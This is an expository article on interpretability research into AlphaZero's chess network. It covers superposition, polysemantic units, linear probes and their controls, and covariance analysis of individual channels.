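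The dense code works only because two pieces never occupy the same square. Four on/off units have 16 possible patterns, which is enough to record either 16 alternatives that never occur together or four concepts that can occur in any combination. Recording 16 concepts that can occur in any combination would take 65,536 patterns.

Composing a representation from separate features can create what Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem. Eight units for files and eight for ranks can record the square of a single knight, whereas a local code needs 64 units. But knights on c7 and f3 activate the same units as knights on c3 and f7 (c, f, 3 and 7), so the code can't distinguish the two arrangements. AlphaZero's input avoids this ambiguity by giving every combination of file and rank its own entry.

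### Four concepts in four units

Concepts can share units without becoming harder to read. For example, a network could represent four concepts with four units by giving each concept either its own unit or a pattern over all four.

| Concept | One unit each | Perpendicular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Passed pawn | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
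| Check | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Fork | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Every two different patterns in the last column are perpendicular, and each pattern multiplied by itself in the same way gives 1.

A position with a bishop pair, a passed pawn and a fork, but no check, has the activations (1, 1, 0, 1) in the local code. In the other code the three patterns add up to (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). To read the passed pawn, a weighted sum uses the passed pawn's own pattern as its weights:

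0.5 × 1.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 1.

The weights for check give 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is also correct. The method works for every combination of the four concepts, at any strength, because the other patterns contribute zero.

Looking at single units would give a very different impression, because the first unit has an activation of 0.5 when any one of the four concepts is present alone, so it seems to respond to unrelated things. Yet the code holds no more information than the local one, because it is the local code with its axes rotated. Olah sets this sense of "distributed" aside as trivial. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that codes with perpendicular patterns are equivalent when they are read using weighted sums. A successful linear probe therefore can't show which of the two codes a network uses.

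Damage affects the two codes differently. Setting the second unit to zero in the local code erases the information about the passed pawn. In the spread-out code, it shifts all four readings by 0.25, to 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, and a cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answers. LibreTexts credits spread-out codes with this kind of resistance, but setting the first unit to zero would shift each reading by 0.75, and the same cut-off would miss all three concepts that are present. With only four units for four concepts, spreading the information only divides the damage among the concepts, and reliable protection requires redundancy.

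Hinton and colleagues point out that perpendicular patterns prevent generalisation as well as interference. If the pattern for a fork of king and rook overlaps with the pattern for a fork of king and queen, a change in the weights that improves the response to one also changes the response to the other. With perpendicular patterns, the network would have to learn about each fork separately.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

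At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third concept has to overlap with the others. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours at angles of 120 degrees. The same arrangement can hold three chess concepts: the right to capture en passant (A), a pawn one step from promotion (B) and a knight fork (C). Their directions are

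A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The readout for a concept is again a weighted sum of the activations, with the concept's direction as the weights, and a threshold then sets negative results to zero. Before the threshold, a concept that is present contributes 1 to its own readout and −1/2 to the readout of every other concept.

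| Concepts present | Readings of A, B, C | After clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Clipping removes all the interference when only one concept is present, whatever its strength. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading by half of its own strength. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.5, the reading for A is 0.75 and the reading for B is 0, as if B were absent. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none is present.

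The activations still determine both concepts when no more than two are present. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues note about the colours, each point in the plane then corresponds to only one mixture. Someone who knew about the interference could correct for it and recover the two strengths. That takes more computation than one weighted sum and a threshold, so adding the second concept makes both less explicit without removing any information.

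### Why rarely co-occurring concepts favour superposition

Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for codes like this one, which store more concepts than there are dimensions. This is the usual meaning in research on neural networks. Van Gelder used the word more broadly, for any sharing of resources, and the four perpendicular patterns are superposed only in his sense.

The arrangement is worthwhile if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is independently present in 1% of positions. About 1% of the positions that contain any of them would then contain more than one, so the readings are nearly always exact. If each were present in half of all positions, 57% of the positions that contain any of them would contain more than one.

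Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the examples, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31, which clipping alone does not remove, so the network also subtracted a small constant before clipping. Networks without clipping never stored more features than they had dimensions.

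The networks also arranged features according to which ones occurred together. They placed features that always appeared together at right angles where possible, and tended to place features that never appeared together in opposite directions. If AlphaZero's network behaves similarly, castling rights and a pawn ending are good candidates for overlapping directions, since a position hardly ever involves both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may require cleaner directions.

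Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with more dimensions. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, this gives 0.5, as in the example. For twice as many directions as there are units in a block of AlphaZero's network, it gives 0.0055. But a single 3×3 convolution can draw on at most nine squares, and each square has only 256 channels. For 512 directions in the 256 dimensions of one square, it gives 0.044. Any pressure towards superposition is therefore likely to be stronger within a square than in the block as a whole.

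Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spaced directions and concepts that are either on or off, one weighted sum and threshold per concept can identify every combination of up to roughly √d active concepts, where d is the number of dimensions. For random combinations, this method nearly always works with up to roughly d / log n active concepts, where n is the total number of concepts. With 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, these expressions come to 16 and about 41, but these numbers are only rough guides because the proofs leave constant factors open.

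### Units that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units and so can't give each concept its own unit.

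A unit can respond to several concepts without superposition, as the first unit in the four-concept example does. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from this kind of mixed response, called polysemanticity. If a unit in AlphaZero responded to both forks and passed pawns, that would show that the code isn't local for those concepts, but not that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

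Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The units' outputs were clipped at zero, as AlphaZero's are, and the task requires this clipping. When the features were common, each unit represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, some units began to represent several, and eventually all of them did. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both kinds of unit, and the most important features tended to keep units of their own. It is therefore reasonable to expect a mixture of local and distributed codes in AlphaZero too, though an artificial task can't show how large each share would be.

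### What clipping at zero does for single units

A single unit corresponds to one of infinitely many directions in the space of activations. In some networks, that direction is no more meaningful than any other. If a network uses its activations only in weighted sums, rotating all the activations and adjusting the next set of weights to match would leave the outputs unchanged but change what every unit responds to.

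Clipping each unit at zero prevents this. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1. Clipping changes them to 1 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates √2 and 0, which clipping leaves unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis and give the neurons of convolutional networks as an example.

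AlphaZero's network sets negative activations to zero at the end of every block, which favours local codes in two ways. First, each threshold produces one new number in one unit, so a fact that takes a threshold to compute, such as the presence of three pieces on particular squares, can easily end up in a single unit. Second, patterns without negative entries are perpendicular only if they share no active units, because each shared unit adds a positive term to their dot product and no negative term can cancel it. The four patterns over four units therefore can't exist in that form at the end of a block.

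Distributed codes can exist in a shifted form. Adding 1 to the second, third and fourth units keeps every combination of the four concepts at or above zero, so the threshold never takes effect, and a later weighted sum can subtract the constant. Small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues learned this kind of shift when the threshold wasn't useful for their task. AlphaZero does need thresholds, since without them it could compute little more than weighted sums of its input. But it may not need every one of them, so clipping encourages a local code without guaranteeing it.

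The incentive to align features with individual channels is weaker in Leela's transformers. Each layer adds its results to a main stream of activations, which passes from layer to layer without clipping. Applying the same rotation to the 768 numbers at every square, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, would leave the network's output almost unchanged. Individual channels in this stream therefore have little special significance. Individual squares remain significant in both designs because the architecture ties each activation to a square.

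The units inside a transformer's layers have thresholds or similar functions, but this doesn't guarantee clear meanings. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three chess players rated how consistently such units in Leela responded. The units averaged 2.05 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for features extracted with a dictionary method.

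### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes, superposition and dictionary methods all rely on some version of an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues state it, the hypothesis has two parts. Activations decompose into features that one can understand independently, and each feature corresponds to a direction. In symbols,

z ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …,

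where z is the list of activations, w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the position. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that a layer begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so one of its units can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction. Features represented in other ways may take several layers to decode.

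The hypothesis is about a network's own features, and a concept that researchers choose may not be one of them. For example, a network can linearly encode the colour of the square each of two bishops stands on without linearly encoding whether those colours differ.

Some exceptions would also remain with a better choice of concepts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent findings of meaningful features that are more complicated than a single direction, including some that occupy several dimensions and don't split into simpler parts. A chess network could, for example, arrange the eight directions of a queen's moves around a circle. Adding north and east would then give north-east, so the activations could not represent north and east as two independent features. Eight linear probes with suitable cut-offs could still identify each direction when it occurred alone, but their accuracy would not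 show that the directions were arranged in a circle.

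## Chess concepts that linear probes read from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes to AlphaZero's activations for well over a hundred chess concepts, at every block and at many points in training. For many of these concepts, a weighted sum of the trained network's activations predicts the concept much better than a weighted sum of the input does. This is the main direct evidence that AlphaZero's network makes chess knowledge explicit. Its strength depends on how much the probes computed themselves and how well the researchers' definitions of the concepts match what the network computes.

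### From a concept to a score

In this study a concept is any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as Stockfish 8's total score for a position. McGrath and colleagues took some concepts from the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and programmed another 116 themselves. These include whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king. A program computes every value, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

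The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions for fitting the probes, 30,000 for choosing settings and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. This left fewer positions for fitting when a concept was rare, but always at least 50,363.

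Each combination of concept, block and saved copy of the network got its own probe. The probe computes

g(zˡ) = w · zˡ + b,

where zˡ is the list of 16,384 activations after block l, w is a list of as many weights, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept the result also goes through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting looks for the w and b that minimise

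average of (g(zˡ) − c)² + λ(|b| + Σ|wᵢ|),

where c is the true value of the concept. The second term is an L1 penalty. It adds a cost in proportion to the size of every weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and makes it harder for the probe to exploit accidents in the data. The researchers chose its strength, λ, by checking which value predicted best on positions that the probe had not seen.

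The penalty on the probe's weights affects which concepts look readable. Computing the exact material balance from AlphaZero's input takes a weight for every piece on every square it can occupy, and the absolute values of those weights add up to 2,656. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) followed the same procedure with λ, the strength of the penalty, set to 0.01 or 0.001. Even at 0.001, the penalty for the exact sum would be 2.66, which adds as much to the loss as an error of 1.6 pawns in every position. If one or two units in a later block represented the balance, the penalty would be almost zero. A probe's score can therefore rise with depth even for a concept that is already a weighted sum of the input.

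For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − E(z) / E₀,

which is the usable information, E₀ − E(z), as a share of E₀. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's squared error is a quarter of the constant guess's, so its typical error is half as large. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. Guessing gives 0, and an accuracy of 90% gives 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues plot the probe scores for each concept as a surface over block and training step. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what concept the probes can predict, when in training this becomes possible, and where in the network. Two edges of the plot serve as controls, because the probe reads the raw input at block 0 and a network with random weights at step 0. As a third control, they replaced the concept with random labels, and the score was zero everywhere.

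### When and where the scores rise

Probe scores for many concepts are low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps, 3% of the way through the run. After that, they are low at the start of the network, rise steeply over the first blocks and level off, typically by block 10. Stockfish's total score follows this pattern. From 64,000 steps onwards, McGrath and colleagues could predict it with an r² above 0.75 from the activations after ten blocks. They infer that the second half of the network either selects moves or computes things not on their list of concepts.

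Other concepts behave differently.

| Concept | Scores in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | rise over the first ten blocks, then level off |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one move | rise throughout the network |
| Simple difference in material | rise with depth |
| Stockfish 8's material score | peak early, then fall |
| Stockfish 8's threats score | peak early, then fall |
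| Stockfish 8's imbalance score (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) | peak early; unreadable from the last block |
| Several facts about pawns | low everywhere |

It makes sense that detecting a mate threat takes many of the network's blocks, because the network has to find a move that gives check, then rule out every flight square, every capture of the checking piece and every way to block the check. The opponent has not yet played this move, so McGrath and colleagues say that detecting the threat is arguably a form of planning one step ahead.

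The researchers repeated the probing on a second network, trained from different random weights, and published a full set of plots for it. This is a useful check because AlphaZero's play varies between training runs. In one standard Ruy Lopez position, the probability of choosing the Berlin defence was 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7% across four runs.

Because AlphaZero's weights are not public, Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the study on a family of Leela networks that share its architecture. They tested eight yes-or-no concepts, plus random labels, on 12 networks from successive stages of training. They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for all of them. Check became readable first, followed by threats to either side's queen. Doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) were easier to read in earlier blocks than in later ones. Their replication covers few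 concepts and none of Stockfish's graded scores, but it shows that the basic result doesn't depend on anything specific to DeepMind's training run.

### Why a concept can fade

When a probe's score falls from one block to the next, the network may have discarded the information. It could have used Stockfish-style imbalance in an early block to compute something else, after which the imbalance was no longer useful. Skip connections copy activations forward, so to discard information, later convolutions must cancel the old pattern, push it below zero so that the threshold removes it, or add so much else to the same units that a weighted sum can no longer separate it out.

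Alternatively, the information may remain in a form that a weighted sum can no longer extract. AlphaZero has to predict the result of the game, and a player who is fourteen pawns ahead is hardly more certain to win than one who is nine ahead. The later blocks might therefore hold a compressed version of the material score, in which large leads are nearly indistinguishable. A linear probe would predict the original score poorly from this compressed version, but a nonlinear probe could undo some of the compression.

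Because the scores come from linear probes, a fall alone does not show which of the two happened. Stockfish's material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, becomes harder to read with depth, but McGrath and colleagues found that the simple difference in material becomes easier to read. So the network evidently still represents who has more material. It probably drops only Stockfish's particular way of valuing it, which there is no reason for AlphaZero to preserve. The material score also fades only in networks with more than 100,000 steps of training, and threats become harder to read as AlphaZero gets stronger. One would expect both results if the network first learns something close to Stockfish's formula and later replaces it with something better.

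### The positions the probe got most wrong

McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of their 30,000 test positions, about 15, where their best probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. This probe read block 10 of the network after a million training steps. In 12 of these positions the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

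Stockfish's evaluation function counts the queen as long as it is on the board. This does little harm in play because Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange before applying the function. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from accounting for the recapture. The researchers take the errors as a sign that the network has learned a minimal form of look-ahead.

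This explanation may be incomplete. Newer versions of Stockfish have a neural network, and Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, found that this network too recognises forks, promotions and mating attacks without any search. Stockfish's search has long been able to play out exchanges, so a network can evidently learn to anticipate captures even when the search it works with can already do this.

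Either way, the probe's predictions for the 12 positions were more accurate than Stockfish's scores, and they count as failures only because those scores were the target.

### How much the probe does by itself

A probe could score highly because of its own ability to learn rather than because of what the activations contain. A probe on one block has 16,385 parameters and three to six training positions per parameter, which gives it considerable capacity to fit arbitrary patterns.

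The random labels in the AlphaZero study don't rule this out. Each position received its own random label and the test positions were new, so any probe would have scored zero, even one that had memorized every training position. The control does confirm that no information leaked from the training set to the test set.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter control for language, to test whether probes that identify parts of speech reveal something about a language network called ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Since most test words also occur in the training text, a probe that memorises words does well on this control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

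A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on parts of speech but made arbitrary labels far easier to fit, which favours the linear probes used on AlphaZero. However, the 71.2% score shows that even a linear probe can memorise many arbitrary labels.

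Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present. Small rises and falls between blocks in a what-when-where plot could have a similar cause if some blocks make particular arrangements of pieces easier to recognise.

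Chess positions rarely repeat, so this control needs adapting. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied one version to AlphaZero networks for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The researchers shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way, then trained a second set of probes to predict the concept in the original board from the network's activations on the shuffled one. The concept still follows from the input by a fixed rule, but what the network has learned about neighbouring cells no longer applies.

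Scrambling the squares would be a good test for forks, which depend on geometry, but a misleading one for the number of bishops, which stays the same however the squares are rearranged. A probe for the number of bishops would do equally well with and without the scrambling, so its selectivity would be close to zero even if the network represented the number exactly.

Researchers also disagree about what control tasks measure. These tasks are based on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after its own method of extracting parts of speech from a language model scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made the method look like the least selective one, while the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description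 Length* (2020) proposes another measure, which McGrath and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. A probe that has to memorise its answers does poorly on this measure even if it is accurate. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a way to interpret a probe's accuracy.

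The untrained network is the most useful control for AlphaZero. A probe of the untrained network uses the same positions, labels and number of activations as a probe of the trained one, so it has the same number of parameters. If the probe's capacity explained the high scores, they should also appear at training step 0. For most concepts they don't, so training must have made these concepts, or something closely correlated with them, easier to read from the activations.

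### Concepts and their stand-ins

Correlation between features is a more serious difficulty. If a concept has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature in the test positions, a probe for the concept can reach an r² of 0.81 even if the network represents only the other feature. Many features are correlated in human games, where a player with more material tends to have more mobile pieces and a safer king, and positions without queens tend to have fewer pawns.

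Stockfish's total score is especially open to this, because it is a sum dominated by a few large terms. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each component contributes to the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 14.1 in 100,000 positions, using Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all combinations of the other components. Material accounted for 57% of the variation, a term for how winnable an ending is for 15%, king safety for 9%, imbalance for 8%, passed pawns for 5%, mobility for 4% and threats for 1%. If Stockfish 8 is similar, a probe could achieve an r² above 0.75 from activations that contain nothing about king safety, mobility or threats. A high score for the total is therefore weak evidence about its smaller parts, which need their own probes.

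Testing a probe on positions where the usual correlations are weaker can reveal whether it is reading a correlated feature instead of the concept itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game and so makes memorised openings useless. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search and, unlike AlphaZero, didn't learn by playing against itself.

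The researchers took six concepts from a collection of 1,500 standard positions that experts had labelled by strategic theme. They also had strong players select and label 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. They fitted three kinds of probe to layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. Two were linear: a logistic regression and a "concept vector", which only has to score positions with the concept higher than positions without it. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the probes fitted to standard positions.

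| Concept | Concept vector, standard test | Concept vector, Chess960 test | Logistic regression, standard test | Logistic regression, Chess960 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advance of f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
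| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The third probe, a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole input sequence, scored between 57% and 67% on standard positions and lost a similar amount on Chess960. Across all three probes, the losses range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, which is less than the 10–20% the paper's abstract gives. Accuracy also fell with depth, from as high as 80–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would score 50%.

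Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". Their results are also consistent with milder readings. The probes kept most of their accuracy on Chess960, so they were picking up more than familiar openings. The network plays much worse at Chess960, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. The study reports no probes on the raw input, so it isn't clear how much the early layers add to the arrangement of the pieces. The network also receives a candidate move along with the position, and the researchers recorded the activations for the move it preferred. A probe for "advance of f, g or h pawns" might partly be detecting that this move is a pawn push on one of those files.

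As in AlphaZero, the decline with depth could mean that the network loses the information or changes its form. The network could also have kept the information elsewhere in the sequence, since the two linear probes read the activations at only one place. When the researchers fitted probes to Chess960 positions alone, several concepts scored even lower than with probes fitted to standard chess. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network, but the scores may also be low because 240 positions are very few for fitting 1,024 weights.

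The results provide little direct evidence about AlphaZero, because the training and the architecture both differ. But the method would suit AlphaZero well. McGrath and colleagues drew both the training and the test positions for their probes from ordinary human games, so a probe that relied on a feature correlated with a concept, rather than on the concept itself, would still do well on the test positions.

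### When the label is wrong

A failed probe can be as misleading as a successful one. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board or the rules. The paper found that the model's activations contain the state of the board, but only nonlinear probes could read it accurately. The natural conclusion was that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

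Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the choice of labels. The original probes had classified each square as black, white or empty, so the new ones instead used mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. The accuracies below are for the last layer they tested.

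| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | not specified | 34.5% |

The reason is the same as for the two bishops on squares of different colours. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. The linear probe could still find the empty squares, so it did better than always guessing the most common state of each square (61.8%).

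Nanda and colleagues also found that adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changes which moves the network predicts, so the relative labels match something it uses. Being able to read the board with a linear probe is not enough to show this. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe could also read the board from a single-layer Othello-GPT, but changing that representation did not affect the predicted moves in the expected way.

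AlphaZero's input already separates the pieces of the player to move from those of the opponent. A probe for White's lead in material, rather than the lead of the player to move, would run into the same problem as in Othello, because its target would change sign depending on which colour is to move. The low scores for pawn concepts might come from a less obvious mismatch between the probe's target and what the network represents. For instance, the network might represent weak pawns only when an enemy piece can attack them. A probe for all weak pawns would then do badly even though the network represented the ones that mattered.

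A probe's definition of a concept is most likely to differ from the network's when chess players disagree about the concept. Whether a king is in check has one right answer, but Stockfish's king safety score is a formula that one group of programmers chose, based on weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the pieces that could attack it. When Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish's neural network, this formula matched its activations poorly. They then looked at positions where the network and the hand-written evaluation differed on which side was clearly better. The formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network's evaluation of these attacks was more realistic, so the formula matched the activations poorly even though the network evaluated king safety better.

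Othello-GPT also differs from AlphaZero in its input. It receives only a list of moves, as does Chess-GPT, a language model trained on written records of chess games. Such a network must infer where the pieces are, so finding the board in its activations is a significant result. This result seems to be common for Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 99% in recovering the board layout from seven language models trained on the game, using a method that needs no labelled examples. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so a probe that finds a knight on c7 in its activations shows only that the network has kept that information. The interesting results are for concepts that the network must compute, such as a mate threat.

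### How high a score is high enough

No probe score marks the point at which a concept becomes explicit. An r² of 0.75 for the total score is far better than guessing, but it leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the studies contain no principle for deciding whether that is enough. On the graded view of explicitness, which needs no cut-off, Stockfish's total score is more explicit after block 10 than in the input.

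Probes for yes-or-no concepts are scored on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the scores overstate how well the probes would work in real games. Suppose a probe for mate threats is right 90% of the time on positions with a threat and on positions without one, which gives it a score of 0.8, and such threats occur in 1% of real game positions. In 10,000 positions, the probe would correctly flag 90 of the 100 threats, but it would also flag 990 of the 9,900 positions without one. Only one flag in twelve would be right. A later block that relied on the same weighted sum would therefore detect mate threats poorly. It could raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more threats.

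The evidence for explicit representation is therefore strongest when a concept has an exact definition and a linear probe predicts it poorly from the raw input and the untrained network, but almost perfectly from some block of the trained network. The evidence is weaker for Stockfish's graded scores. A moderately high r² may mean that the probe is using a correlated feature, and a low r² may mean only that AlphaZero evaluates positions differently from Stockfish.

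## What single activations and channels in AlphaZero respond to

Linear probes don't establish how many units AlphaZero uses to represent a concept. McGrath and colleagues found that probes can be accurate using only a small fraction of a block's units, and they infer that channels specialise in distinct functions. This seems to conflict with their description, later in the same paper, of a block's 16,384 activations as a distributed encoding of many concepts.

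Both statements can be true, because one is about how many units represent a single concept and the other is about the block as a whole. The paper doesn't report how small the fraction is, but even 1% of a block is 164 units. If each of the researchers' 209 concepts used 1% of the units, the average unit would help represent about two concepts. Each concept would use a small part of the block but still be a pattern over many units that also help represent other concepts.

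McGrath and colleagues also examined the activations directly, because probes can't show what an individual unit does. They used two methods that don't require a list of concepts.

### Comparing activations with the pieces on the board

Activation-input covariance measures how a unit's activation varies with the presence of a given piece on a given square. For an activation z and an input entry x, it is

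cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where E is the average over a collection of positions. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games and the fully trained network. For each unit they examined, they drew all twelve kinds of piece on one board and made a piece more opaque where its covariance was higher. They left out negative values. A blank square in such a picture may therefore be one that has to be empty or one that makes no difference.

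The researchers concentrated on units at e4. In the first block, they arbitrarily chose to look at the first fifteen of the 256 channels. They then searched for units that respond to a type of move. The table lists some of their findings.

| Channel, at e4 in the first block | Pattern that goes with a high activation |
|---|---|
| 6 | pieces on d3, e3 and f3, with the six squares in front of them empty |
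| 8 | a central light-squared bishop of the opponent |
| 10 | opposing central pawns |
| 23 and 90 | a piece that moves diagonally (bishop or queen), on f3 or e4 |
| 33 and 92 | an opposing piece that moves in straight lines (rook or queen), on e5 |
| 91 | a bishop or queen on d5, and a rook or queen on e3 |

The units in the last three rows detect kinds of piece rather than available moves, since a unit in the first block has no information about whether the path beyond the neighbouring squares is clear. Channel 91 seems to respond to two unrelated patterns, a bishop on d5 and a rook on e3. Both pieces attack e4, so the unit could also be described as marking attacks on e4 from two of the eight directions. Whether a unit represents one thing or several depends partly on which concepts the observer has in mind.

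Covariance also picks up correlations between pieces in human games. The picture for channel 6 includes rooks on a1 and a8, but the unit at e4 can't respond to them, because its single convolution covers only the squares from d3 to f5. McGrath and colleagues explain that the channel's pattern occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are still on their starting squares. In the first block, researchers can identify such misleading correlations from the architecture. From the third block on, a unit at e4 can depend on any square, so they would have to remove the rook from the position and check whether the activation changed.

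The method favours common pieces too. If a piece stands on a square in a share q of the positions, the covariance equals

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the unit's average activations with and without the piece. Suppose a bishop on e4 raises the average by 5 but occurs in only 1% of positions, while a knight on c3 raises it by 0.5 and occurs in 30%. The covariances are about 0.05 and 0.105, so the knight appears twice as strongly in the picture although the unit responds ten times as much to the bishop.

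Covariance can fail to show that a unit responds to a combination of pieces. Suppose each player has one bishop, and a unit is active exactly when the two bishops stand on squares of different colours. If all four combinations of colours are equally common, the unit's covariance with the colour of either bishop's square is zero. Covariance is therefore more useful in the early blocks, where units compute simple functions of a few squares, than in the later ones.

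### Units that keep their pattern and units that change it

McGrath and colleagues followed two of the e4 units through all twenty blocks. The picture for channel 10 stays largely the same from the first block to the last, so information about opposing central pawns seems to pass forward through the skip connections. They suggest that the network keeps such information because the last block still needs the locations of the pieces to assign its probability to legal moves.

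The pattern associated with channel 8 changes across blocks, from the opponent's light-squared bishop to an opposing pawn on e4, and then to a knight on c3, which attacks e4. The knight is two files from e4, outside the range of the first block but within that of the second. All three patterns involve the centre, and the last two concern e4, so the channel may be incorporating more information relevant to that square in later blocks. But knights on c3 are common in grandmaster games, so the final pattern could also reflect a unit that responds to some other feature of the same openings. In either case, "channel 8" has no fixed meaning across the network, so a description of a unit has to include its block.

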